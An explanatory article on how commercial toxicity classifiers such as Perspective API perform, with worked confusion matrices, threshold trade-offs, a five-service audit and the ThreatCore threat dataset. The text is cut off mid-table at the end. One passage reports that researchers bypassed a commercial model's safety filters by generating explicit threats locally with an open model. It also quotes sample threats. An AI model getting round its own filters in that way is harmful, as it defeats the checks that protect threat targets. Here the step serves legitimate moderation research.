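# Precision and recall in commercial toxicity scoring tools: why Perspective API and its rivals catch open abuse and miss veiled threats

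## What does a toxicity scoring tool return, and what do precision and recall measure?

Toxicity scoring tools are commercial services that return numbers estimating how abusive a piece of text is. News sites, game platforms and social networks use them to sort more comments than their staff could read, and researchers use them to measure abuse online. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call another, here over the internet.) In several tests, Perspective was almost always right when it flagged a text, but it flagged only a small share of the abuse and almost none of the threats that avoid openly violent words. These misses matter to the people who receive such threats, to platforms that believe they are filtering them out, and to anyone now choosing another tool because Perspective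 closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Who built Perspective and who uses it

Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas and was renamed in 2016. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The staff came away thinking that abuse makes people fall silent or leave, and the tool's definition of toxicity still includes that idea. Jigsaw developed Perspective with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team and launched it in February 2017. The New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia were testing it at the time, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017).

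Careful moderation takes time, and in 2016 the New York Times could open only about 10 per cent of its articles to comments. Adams (2018), in the Google blog post *New York Times*, reported that Perspective had let the paper triple the number of articles open to comments. That was still well short of the 80 per cent that the Times had hoped to reach by the end of 2017, as CNN (2017) reported.

By Jigsaw's own count, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021 (Jigsaw, 2021). The company's later, undated page, *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, puts the figure at almost two billion a day, from more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages.

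Perspective's four main commercial rivals are OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google Cloud's Natural Language API. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited all five in *Lost in Moderation* (2025). Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint were free, while the other three billed by volume.

### From a comment to an action

Suppose a reader types "You are an idiot" under a news article. The site's software sends the comment to Perspective with a list of attributes to score, and Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1 for each. Google's *Get started with Perspective API* calls this number a "summary score" and names the request method AnalyzeComment.

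Six attributes make up the usual set. The table condenses Jigsaw's definitions, most of which *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) reprints.

| Attribute | What the score is meant to pick up |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion |
| Severe toxicity | Very hateful or aggressive comments; mild rudeness and friendly swearing should score low |
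| Insult | Insulting or inflammatory remarks about a person or a group |
| Profanity | Swear words and other obscene language |
| Identity attack | Hateful remarks about someone because of their identity |
| Threat | An intention to inflict pain, injury or violence on a person or a group |

The comment about the idiot might get a toxicity score of 0.8. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives this example and explains the score as 8 in 10 people finding the comment toxic. That explanation reflects how Jigsaw trained the models. Between three and ten paid raters looked at each training comment, and the share who ticked an attribute became the label. A comment that six of ten raters found toxic was labelled 0.6. ModsysML's *Google*, a software project's copy of the documentation, gives the details. The model then learned to predict such labels for new text, so a score estimates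 how likely a reader is to object. Rieder and Skop point out that it doesn't measure severity. A petty insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a sentence that frightens only its target.

A score of 0.8 may not mean that eight readers in ten would call the comment toxic. A score is calibrated if it matches the real frequency of abuse among texts with that score. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Perspective's scores are not calibrated, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Hardly any real comment section is half toxic, so it is safer to use the scores to rank comments than to read them as percentages.

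Perspective scores the text without considering the article, the previous comment, the writer's history or the target's identity. The system scored only the first 501 characters of an input, so it could leave out an abusive last line in a long message. Hartmann and colleagues note that the published documentation does not mention this limit.

The customer then picks a threshold, the score at or above which a text counts as abusive. Coral, a commenting platform that Vox Media owns and many newspapers use, set its default at 0.8. "You are an idiot" scores right at that threshold, so suppose the writer adds a swear word and the score rises to 0.9. Under the procedure in Coral's *Toxic Comments*, the writer first sees a warning and gets a chance to rephrase. If the new version scores below 0.8, it appears on the page. Otherwise, the software holds it in a queue for a human moderator to accept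 or reject.

Other customers use the same toxicity score differently. FACEIT, a gaming platform, issues warnings or bans based on the score, and players can appeal to a human. The New York Times built a tool, Moderator, that sorts comments for its staff and approves those most likely to pass a manual check. Jigsaw says that in a controlled study with the newspaper group McClatchy, 40 per cent of users changed their comment after seeing a warning. Jigsaw's research group, Conversation AI, advised against fully automated moderation, saying the models make too many errors.

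Human review is better at correcting false alarms than missed abuse, though. In a set-up like Coral's, moderators see the comments that the tool flags, so they can release a harmless one held back by mistake. But an abusive comment with a low score goes straight onto the page, and no moderator looks at it unless somebody complains.

Researchers also apply thresholds, usually to count abuse. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online advice about technology-facilitated abuse, scored 10,845 Reddit comments on the six attributes and treated any score above 0.5 as positive. A comment that scored 0.6 for toxicity would count as toxic in that study but pass on a site that uses Coral's default threshold.

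### Toxicity, hate speech and threats

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also likely to drive other people away from the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues observe that the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone, so the training labels cover more than the published definition does. The claim that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful, since some experiments have found that people spend less time on social media when toxic posts are removed from their feeds.

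Hate speech differs from toxicity in that it attacks people on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. "You are an idiot" is toxic but not hate speech. Perspective's scores reflect this difference. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) found that the texts on which the toxicity and identity attack scores disagreed most were harmless swearing, abuse of individuals and slurs that a group had reclaimed for itself. These texts scored high on toxicity and low on identity attack.

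Hate speech can also be civil in tone. Implicit hate speech demeans a group by hint, stereotype or code, without slurs. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without using a swear word or naming a group.

A threat is different again, because it is defined by the harm it announces. An explicit threat states an intent to harm someone, as in "I will break your legs." A veiled threat conveys that intent without openly violent words, such as "Your daughter walks home alone, doesn't she?" Jigsaw's definition of the threat attribute requires only an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence, so on paper it covers both sentences. Its definition of toxicity fits the second one badly, because the question is not rude in any ordinary sense, though it would certainly make most people leave a discussion.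 Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers and found that much of the research that relies on Perspective nevertheless keeps the toxicity score and discards the other five.

These distinctions affect how to interpret any test of the tool, because people may have labelled the test texts for toxicity, hate speech, incivility or threats. When Perspective misses a text in a hate speech test, the model may have failed to detect toxicity, or the text may be hateful without being toxic in Jigsaw's sense. In either case, the tool fails to flag the text for a platform that wants to remove it.

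### Counting the right and wrong flags

A hypothetical site receives 10,000 comments in a day. People read all of them and find 500 abusive and 9,500 harmless, so the prevalence of abuse, its share of all comments, is 5 per cent. A scoring tool with a threshold of 0.8 then classifies the same comments. The results fit into a two-by-two table called a confusion matrix.

| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
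|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 410 | 9,490 | 9,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The 90 abusive comments that the tool flagged are true positives, and the 10 harmless ones it flagged are false positives. The 410 abusive comments it missed are false negatives, and the 9,490 harmless ones it didn't flag are true negatives. The usual measures are all calculated from these four numbers.

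Precision is the share of flagged texts that are abusive. If 90 of 100 flagged texts are abusive, precision is 0.90, and a moderator reviewing them will agree with the tool nine times in ten.

Recall is the share of abusive texts that the tool flags. If it flags 90 out of 500, recall is 0.18. The false negative rate is the share it misses, here 410 out of 500, or 0.82, and it always equals one minus recall. A moderator who sees only flagged comments can't work out either rate, because someone has to read the comments that the tool did not flag to find the abuse it missed.

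The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the tool flags. Here it flags 10 out of 9,500, or about 0.1 per cent, which is the risk to an ordinary commenter. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 10 per cent here because the same ten comments are divided by all flagged comments. That share measures the moderator's wasted effort.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless here. The tool classified 90 abusive and 9,490 harmless comments correctly, which gives it an accuracy of 95.8 per cent even though it missed more than four fifths of the abuse. A site that switched the tool off and published everything would score 95 per cent, because 95 per cent of the comments were harmless. The problem gets worse as abuse gets rarer. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, publishing everything is 99 per cent accurate.

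Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With 0.90 and 0.18 this gives 0.324 ÷ 1.08, or 0.30. The plain average would be 0.54, but the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so high precision alone cannot produce a good F1. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test by Gervais and colleagues on tweets by members of the US Congress. Measured against human judgements of political incivility, Perspective's F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. The score is probably low partly because incivility is not the same as toxicity.

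The invented tool fails conservatively, in that it seldom flags text wrongly but misses most of what it should flag. The opposite failure is over-flagging, where a tool catches most of the abuse but also flags a great deal of harmless speech. Hartmann and colleagues use the terms under-moderation and over-moderation, and tie the first to a high false negative rate and the second to a high false positive rate. The same tool can do both on different kinds of text.

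### What the threshold changes

Changing the threshold can also move the same tool from one failure to the other, with no change to its model. Suppose the invented site keeps that day's scores and tries two lower thresholds.

| Threshold | Abusive texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.1% | 0.30 | 95.8% |
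| 0.5 | 300 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.1% | 0.60 | 96.0% |
| 0.2 | 450 | 2,050 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 21.6% | 0.30 | 79.0% |

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall rises or stays the same. Precision usually falls, because the newly flagged texts have lower scores and more of them are harmless. At 0.2, the precision and recall values from the first row are swapped. F1 is 0.30 in both rows, although the site lets through 410 abusive comments at the higher threshold and holds back 2,050 harmless ones at 0.2. F1 alone does not show a customer which kind of error to expect.

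AUC, short for area under the curve, is a common measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random abusive text scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Moving the threshold doesn't change the scores, so the AUC stays the same. The invented site has 500 × 9,500 such pairs, or 4.75 million, and AUC is the share of them that the tool puts in the right order. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

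The name comes from a graph that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Joining the table's three points with straight lines and extending the line to the corners of the graph gives an area underneath of about 0.90. That is a respectable figure, but the same tool caught 18 per cent of the abuse at a threshold of 0.8.

Jigsaw's own figures for Perspective are AUC scores, which don't depend on the threshold. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUC of 0.974 for the existing English model on comments from the service's live traffic, and 0.877 for Perspective on a public set of comments in several other languages. AUC does depend on the texts, and comments that resemble the training data are the easiest test for a model. A publisher can't tell from either figure how much abuse a threshold of 0.8 would miss.

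AUC helps separate two causes of low recall. If abusive texts mostly score above harmless ones but below the customer's threshold, AUC is high, and a lower threshold will catch much of the abuse with a tolerable number of false positives. If a certain kind of abuse scores no higher than ordinary conversation, AUC on those texts is near 0.5, and any threshold low enough to catch them will flag ordinary conversation at about the same rate.

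## How well do commercial tools detect overt and implicit abuse?

The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues measured how much abuse Perspective and its four main rivals miss at a given threshold, and how much harmless text they flag. Perspective flagged about 79 per cent of the overt abuse in one dataset and about 25 per cent of the implicit hate speech in another. Roughly 95 per cent of its flags were correct in both, but it flagged many harmless texts in the audit's other two datasets.

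### How the audit worked

The auditors couldn't inspect the companies' models, so they sent texts to each service and studied the returned scores, making about five million queries between March and August 2024. They ran the main comparison in the spring and repeated it in the summer, with consistent results. The companies may have changed their models since, and outsiders would struggle to tell, because only Google disclosed a model version.

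The texts came from four public datasets.

| Dataset | Kind of abuse | Texts used | Where the texts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Overt | 50,000 | Online comments written by people, 48 words long on average |
| HateXplain | Overt | 14,000 | Short posts written by people; annotators also marked the words behind their decisions |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) | Implicit | 33,000 | Posts written by people, with a focus on stereotypes and hints |
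| ToxiGen | Implicit | 7,800 | Partly machine-written sentences, 18 words long on average |

The auditors aimed for test sets that were half abusive and half harmless. For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, they kept only texts that every annotator had labelled the same way. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the disputed texts, which are probably the hardest for a tool to classify.

Each service scores a text on several categories. Perspective has six attributes, while Google has 16 categories, including topics such as politics and religion. For each dataset, the audit used the highest score among the categories that best matched the dataset's labels. It gives a threshold of 0.5 only for its word-attribution test, but it probably used the same threshold for the error rates. If so, a site with Coral's default of 0.8 would miss at least as much abuse as the services missed in the audit,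 and probably more.

### Perspective's results on the four datasets

On Civil Comments, Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3 per cent of the harmless comments and missed 20.9 per cent of the abusive ones. On ToxiGen it wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent and missed 75.4 per cent. The audit does not list precision, but when half the texts are abusive it follows from recall and the false positive rate:

precision = recall ÷ (recall + false positive rate)

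For Civil Comments this gives 0.791 ÷ (0.791 + 0.033), or 0.96. For ToxiGen it gives 0.246 ÷ (0.246 + 0.012), or 0.95.

| Dataset | False positive rate | False negative rate | Recall | Precision on balanced data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (overt) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 79% | 96% | 0.972 |
| ToxiGen (implicit) | 1.2% | 75.4% | 25% | 95% | 0.829 |
| HateXplain (overt) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 79% | 65% | 0.702 |
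| SBIC (implicit) | 21.8% | 55.0% | 45% | 67% | 0.739 |

ToxiGen is the clearest case of a tool missing hate because it flags too cautiously. Given 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless sentences, Perspective would flag 246 hateful and 12 harmless ones.

The audit's F1 of 55.5 per cent for Perspective on ToxiGen understates this failure. The figure matches the error rates only if it averages the F1 for hateful texts with the F1 for harmless ones. For hateful texts alone, F1 is about 39 per cent.

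Jigsaw's models also had trouble with subtle abuse outside ToxiGen, so that dataset's artificial sentences probably don't fully explain the poor result. Lees and colleagues tested the company's newer models on covertly toxic texts, such as microaggressions. Even after extra training on that kind of text, the best model reached an AUC of only 0.607, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

On HateXplain, Perspective caught the same share of abuse as on Civil Comments, but it flagged harmless texts about 13 times as often. One likely reason is that the dataset and the tool define abuse differently. The words that contributed most to these false flags included "loser", "coward" and a swear word. A post that calls someone a loser may not be hate speech, but it is an insult, and Perspective is meant to give insults a high score. A news site that wants polite discussion might welcome many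 of these flags, but a researcher counting hate speech would have to treat them as errors. However, the difference in definitions can't justify flags caused by the word "gay", which was also on the list.

On SBIC, Perspective missed more than half of the hateful posts and flagged more than a fifth of the harmless ones. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, because the harmless post scored higher in about a quarter of the pairs that matched a hateful post with a harmless one.

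### The other four services

The next table gives each service's false positive rate followed by its false negative rate, in per cent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / about 54 (printed as 33.2) |
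| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |

The audit's error rates for OpenAI on ToxiGen need correcting. When half of a dataset is hateful, accuracy equals 100 per cent minus the average of the two error rates. The other four services' ToxiGen figures fit this formula to within a tenth of a point, but OpenAI's error rates would give an accuracy of 80.6 per cent, and the audit reports 70.3. The reported accuracy implies that OpenAI's tool missed about 54 per cent of the hateful sentences, which also fits its reported F1. OpenAI had the highest AUC on ToxiGen, 0.872, which supports Hartmann and colleagues' statement that it did best there, but at the threshold they used it was level with Amazon.

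The HateXplain figures fail the same check for all five services, but they would pass if about 59 per cent of the posts were hateful instead of half. Perspective's precision on HateXplain would then be about 73 per cent, still far below its 96 per cent on Civil Comments.

Every service missed a larger share of the abuse in the two implicit datasets than in either overt one. This is the audit's best-supported result, because it holds for five separately run tools and for both human-written and machine-written text. Every service also had its highest false positive rate on HateXplain.

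Google's Natural Language API has the opposite problem to Perspective. It missed only 1.8 per cent of the abuse in Civil Comments, but it flagged 58.4 per cent of the harmless comments. On HateXplain, its scores had an AUC of 0.522, barely better than chance. In a part of ToxiGen with 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, it flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. The auditors suggest that Google may have chosen to err on the side of caution because it expected humans to review the flags. A site that deleted flagged comments automatically would remove a large share of harmless comments.

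OpenAI's endpoint was conservative on SBIC, where it flagged 9 per cent of harmless posts and missed 53.4 per cent of hateful ones. On HateXplain it did the opposite, flagging 41.1 per cent of harmless posts and missing only 8.9 per cent of hateful ones. Whether a tool fails conservatively therefore depends on the dataset and the threshold, so saying that Perspective "fails conservatively" without naming them is too broad.

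### Does Civil Comments flatter Perspective?

Perspective got its best result on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw itself had published. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a test set of nearly two million comments and used it to look for bias in two Perspective models. The paper defined toxicity as Perspective does. Perspective's training data also came from online discussions, including comments from Wikipedia and the New York Times, according to *biases in toxicity detection models*. Civil Comments therefore tests Perspective on the task it was built for, with the kind of text it was trained on.

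The AUC figures are consistent with Perspective benefiting from familiarity with Civil Comments. It scored 0.972 on that dataset and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three. OpenAI's AUC was between 0.87 and 0.88 on three of the four datasets, including Civil Comments, and 0.81 on SBIC. But Amazon's tool, which Jigsaw didn't build, also had its highest AUC on Civil Comments, at 0.974. Amazon may have trained on the dataset, which has been public for years, or the comments may be easy to classify, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

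In an earlier test, Lees and colleagues trained several models on labelled comments from Perspective's live traffic, then tested them on Civil Comments without further training. On unaltered text, all of them did about as well as the version of Perspective in use at the time. Another result in the paper implies that one of these models had an AUC of about 0.87, so Perspective's was probably close to that.

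A model can therefore do fairly well on Civil Comments without being trained on it, though 0.87 is ten points below the audit's figure. The audit's use of unanimous labels probably explains much of the gap, since Lees and colleagues don't mention removing disputed comments. Changes to Perspective between the two tests might explain some of it too. Either way, the 79 per cent recall on Civil Comments is best read as a favourable estimate for overt abuse. Software can still do better on these comments, since Hanley and Durumeric, in a 2025 study of toxicity and partisanship on Twitter, trained an open-source detector that beat Perspective on the Civil Comments test set.

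Perspective does less well on text other than comments under articles. Lees and colleagues also tested it on tweets that people had labelled for hatred of women or immigrants. Its F1, averaged over hateful and non-hateful tweets, was 52.0 per cent. The task was hard for other models too, as the best published model trained on those tweets reached only 56.4 per cent.

Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of civility in American news and concluded that the tool was inadequate for measuring incivility there. Most news text is civil or close to it, and the scores were noisy in that range, so a tool that can pick out flagrant insults can still be poor at comparing two fairly polite broadcasters.

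### Results for different groups

Hartmann and colleagues also used a measure called pinned AUC to compare texts about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. For texts about Muslims, for example, they mixed those texts with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset and calculated the AUC of the mixture. If a tool scores texts about Muslims too high, the harmless ones will outrank abusive texts about other people, and the pinned AUC will fall.

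The pinned AUC will also fall if the tool scores abuse of Muslims too low, so a low value could reflect either error. Borkan and colleagues, some of whom had helped to invent the measure, had already warned that a single number can hide different kinds of bias. They proposed separate AUCs instead. One compares harmless texts about a group with abusive texts about everyone else, and a low value suggests false positives. Another compares abusive texts about the group with harmless texts about everyone else, and a low value suggests missed abuse. The audit kept the pinned AUC but also examined the two error rates for each group.

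Perspective's pinned AUC on Civil Comments ranged from 0.86 for texts about LGBTQIA+ people to 0.98 for texts about Latinx people. On ToxiGen, texts about Latinx people had the lowest score of the eight groups, at 0.72, and texts about women had the highest, at 0.90. Part of the difference in the Latinx scores may be chance, because the Civil Comments sample had only 130 comments about Latinx people. Still, one dataset is not enough to judge which group Perspective serves best or worst.

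Some rivals did much worse. Microsoft's pinned AUC for LGBTQIA+ people on ToxiGen was 0.49, about the same as chance. Google's pinned AUC for Jewish people on HateXplain was 0.31, which means its tool usually scored the harmless text in a pair higher than the toxic one.

The tools tended to over-flag speech about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, and most of them often missed hate speech against disabled people. They, and Microsoft's tool especially, also missed hate speech against Asian and Latinx people. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the companies' training data contain too few examples of hate speech against these groups.

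### Swapping one identity for another

Differences between groups could also arise because one group's examples are harder. The auditors' second experiment avoids this problem by changing only the word for the group. For example, they scored "Being Muslim is fun" and "Being Christian is fun", then subtracted the first score from the second. Averaged over the five services, the Muslim version scored 0.42 and the Christian version 0.36, a difference of −0.06. A negative difference means that the sentence naming the marginalised group scored higher. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, so that difference was positive.

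The auditors inserted 34 such word pairs into short artificial sentences, which gave 25,738 sentence pairs, and into posts from HateXplain, which gave another 9,190.

Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores of all five services in both sets of sentences. The mean difference was −0.24 for "gay", compared with −0.05 for "LGBTQ+". A shift of 0.24 would lift a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, over a threshold of 0.5. Amazon's tool had the strongest bias overall, against words for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's had the least. Words for Latinx people mostly lowered the score compared with "white".

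Naming a group changed the score more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. A hateful sentence already contains other words that push its score towards the maximum, so the group's name can add little. This bias therefore mainly causes false positives. But a group whose name lowers the score may get less protection, which would be consistent with the tools missing hate against Asian and Latinx people.

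The test works best on the artificial sentences, because a swap can change the meaning of a real post. One HateXplain post complained about the Muslim world's treatment of Christians, and after the swap it complained about the Christian world's treatment of Christians. The experiment also provides almost no evidence on disability, because the artificial set contained no sentences on the subject and the real posts supplied only 31.

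### Which words and sentences cause the errors?

The third experiment estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. The auditors used SHAP, which takes a game theory formula for dividing a team's winnings among its members and uses it to divide a text's score among its words. The software hides different combinations of words, sends the rest to the service for scoring, and calculates how much each word adds on average. This takes so many queries that testing Perspective and Microsoft required two weeks of continuous requests, even though the auditors analysed only misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain.

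Words such as "gay", "jews", "muslim" and "black" were often among those that raised the score most in harmless texts that the tools flagged. Of the top 50 such words for Google, 26 were identity terms. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score in hateful texts that the tools missed. For Perspective on ToxiGen, the five words that lowered it most included "lucky", "protect" and "greatest".

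The list of words behind Perspective's false positives on ToxiGen is less reliable because, at a false positive rate of 1.2 per cent, it could be based on only about 47 harmless sentences. The auditors also didn't run SHAP on correctly classified texts, so the word lists can't show how often the same words led to a correct decision. The swap test is better evidence that identity terms change scores, because it covers both correctly and incorrectly classified sentences.

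Two of the auditors read a sample of the errors, 928 false positives and 1,086 misses, and sorted them by type. Their agreement on a shared portion was moderate to substantial, with a kappa of about 0.6 for both kinds of error. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the main types as a share of each service's errors.

| Type of error | Perspective | Range for the other four |
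|---|---|---|
| **Harmless text flagged** | | |
| Slur or swear word used without hate | 23% | 5–16% |
| Description of a hateful topic without endorsing it | 16% | 9–35% |
| Reply that opposes hate speech | 9% | 6–9% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 6% | 15–27% |
| Hateful after all, in the readers' view | 13% | 2–10% |
| **Hateful text missed** | | |
| Implicit hate, including jokes and sarcasm | 24% | 19–28% |
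| Hate phrased as a neutral description | 20% | 15–22% |
| Unfamiliar name or paraphrase for the group | 8% | 8–15% |
| Hate that contains positive words | 8% | 4–9% |
| Not hateful after all, in the readers' view | 11% | 7–12% |

Perspective's false positives more often involved bad language and less often the mere mention of a group, which fits a tool trained to predict whether readers will find a comment rude. The four kinds of genuine miss in the table make up 60 per cent of Perspective's misses, and in all four a writer can express hatred without a familiar slur. Spelling tricks, which people often use to get round filters, accounted for only 2 per cent.

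The readers thought that 11 per cent of the texts Perspective had "missed" were wrongly labelled hateful, and they were unsure about another 12 per cent. If those shares hold for ToxiGen, removing both groups would lower Perspective's false negative rate there from 75 per cent to about 70, so bad labels would explain only a small part of the failure. The auditors did not count threats separately, so measuring how many threats Perspective misses requires a dedicated dataset such as ThreatCore.

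## How many threats does Perspective miss?

In *ThreatCore*, Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi (2026) ran 21,764 texts through Perspective and counted a threat score of 0.7 or more as a flag. Perspective caught 22 per cent of the explicit threats and about half of one per cent of the implicit ones, and about 96 per cent of its flags were correct. The low rate for implicit threats is consistent with the 2025 audit's findings on implicit hate speech. The 22 per cent figure is more surprising, because Perspective caught about 79 per cent of the overt abuse in that audit.

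### What counts as a threat

Bruni and colleagues define a threat as a statement that announces harm, injury or punishment to a person, organisation or country, mainly to frighten the target or force it to do or stop doing something. Insults and hatred don't qualify unless the writer also conveys an intent to cause harm. Every text in the dataset belongs to one of three classes.

| Class | What the text does | Example |
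|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat | Openly expresses an intent to harm, with or without swearing | "He needs to be tortured" (from the dataset) |
| Implicit threat | Conveys the intent without words such as "kill", often through metaphor, a calm tone or a reference to outside events | "Your daughter walks home alone, doesn't she?" (invented) |
| Non-threat | Conveys no intent to harm, though it may be vulgar, hateful or violent | "Lock her up!" (from the dataset) |

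The line between explicit and implicit is less clear than the table suggests. "He needs to be tortured" calls for violence without announcing a plan, so its label was probably based on the violent word. Other definitions would exclude the sentence. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reproduces a set of platform rules that limit "violent threats" to declared intentions, such as "I will kill you", and cover wishes and calls for harm separately. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), which coded 30,000 posts for violence, does not count a call for one country to invade another as an actual threat.

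Threat assessors drew similar distinctions long before automated moderation. *School Shooter Threat Assessment* (O'Toole, 2000) set out an FBI procedure for judging threats by students, and Education Week (2000) described its four categories. A direct threat names an act and a target, such as a bomb in the school gym. In a conditional threat, the speaker promises to set off the bomb unless somebody pays. ThreatCore would presumably class both as explicit. A veiled threat is implicit because it only hints at violence and leaves the victim to interpret it. The FBI's example of an indirect threat, "the gym could explode", is harder to place because it contains a violent word but no stated intent.

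A veiled threat may be as serious as an open one. *Perseus's Shield* (Hurt, 2025) compared 14 real threat texts and found more hostility in those whose writers did not go on to commit violence. Fourteen texts are too few for a general rule, but the finding is a reason not to equate violent wording with danger.

### Relabelling old threats and generating new ones

Threats are rare in public datasets. In a set of 1.7 million comments released by Jigsaw, only 1,457, less than 0.1 per cent, were called threats by about seven in ten raters. Bruni and colleagues therefore collected texts that earlier researchers had labelled as threats. Two annotators, a doctoral candidate and a master's student, independently relabelled them under the new definition.

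| Dataset | Source | Original threats | Explicit | Implicit | Not threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Unintended Bias | News comments | 1,457 | 1,076 | 56 | 325 |
| Latent Hatred | Twitter | 666 | 149 | 64 | 453 |
| DynHate | Written for the dataset | 606 | 476 | 47 | 83 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | Gab | 918 | 329 | 88 | 494 |
| ETHOS | YouTube and Reddit | 142 | 108 | 11 | 23 |
| BREE-HD | Twitter | 2,093 | 901 | 82 | 1,110 |
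| ThreatGram101 | Telegram | 10,051 | 3,296 | 461 | 6,294 |

The merged dataset has 15,691 texts, slightly fewer than the rows add up to, and the annotators rejected 56 per cent of them as threats. Most of the rejected texts came from ThreatGram101, which has a category of "judicial threats" that are mostly demands for someone's arrest. The annotators rejected 4,510 of those 4,658 texts. The team left out an eighth dataset, OLID, because the annotators found only 21 threats among its 4,088 targeted insults.

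The annotators agreed with more of Jigsaw's labels, confirming 78 per cent of its threats. ThreatCore gives Wikipedia as the source of these comments, but *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same collection as comments on news articles. The collection is the Civil Comments dataset that the audit used.

This way of collecting texts affects both error rates. Almost every non-threat in ThreatCore is a text somebody once took for a threat, so the non-threats are harder to classify than ordinary conversation. Threats that earlier annotators overlooked never entered the dataset, which probably kept out many veiled ones. Only about 800 of the 15,691 texts were implicit threats.

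To get more, Bruni and colleagues used the language model Grok-3 to write 4,073 implicit threats. Some refer to real crimes, accidents and disasters that happened after the models' training data ended, so a model could not rely on having seen the case in training. Safety filters hindered generating explicit threats through a commercial service, so the team generated 2,000 on its own computers with Qwen 2.5, a small open model. The annotators then checked all 6,073 by hand and moved 532 into the non-threat class.

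| Class | From existing datasets | Machine-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit threats | 6,130 | 1,416 | 7,546 |
| Implicit threats | 796 | 4,125 | 4,921 |
| Non-threats | 8,765 | 532 | 9,297 |
| Total | 15,691 | 6,073 | 21,764 |

The two annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 on the existing texts and 0.96 on the machine-written ones. But they worked from the same written guidelines, so these figures measure how consistently they applied the definition, not whether a person who received the messages would read them the same way. Raters may disagree less about threats than about toxicity in general. When Goyal and colleagues had separate groups of African American, LGBTQ and other raters assess 25,500 comments, the groups differed sharply over toxicity in about 12 per cent of comments and over threats in about half a per cent. But most of those comments were obviously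 not threats, which makes agreement easy.

### Perspective's results at a threshold of 0.7

The choice of 0.7 follows two earlier studies, including *AMAQA* (2025), a dataset of Telegram messages that Bruni and Tesconi built with others. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* used 0.5 for the same attribute, so 0.7 isn't a universal convention.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
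| Explicit threats | 0.962 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Implicit threats | 0.283 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Non-threats | 0.462 | 0.993 | 0.630 |

Bruni and colleagues call this "strongly conservative behavior". One threat score with one threshold cannot label a threat as explicit or implicit. The paper doesn't explain how the team got three rows of results from a yes-or-no flag, but the figures are consistent with scoring each kind of threat against the same group of wrongly flagged non-threats. On that assumption, the class sizes give these approximate counts, which do not appear in the paper.

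| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
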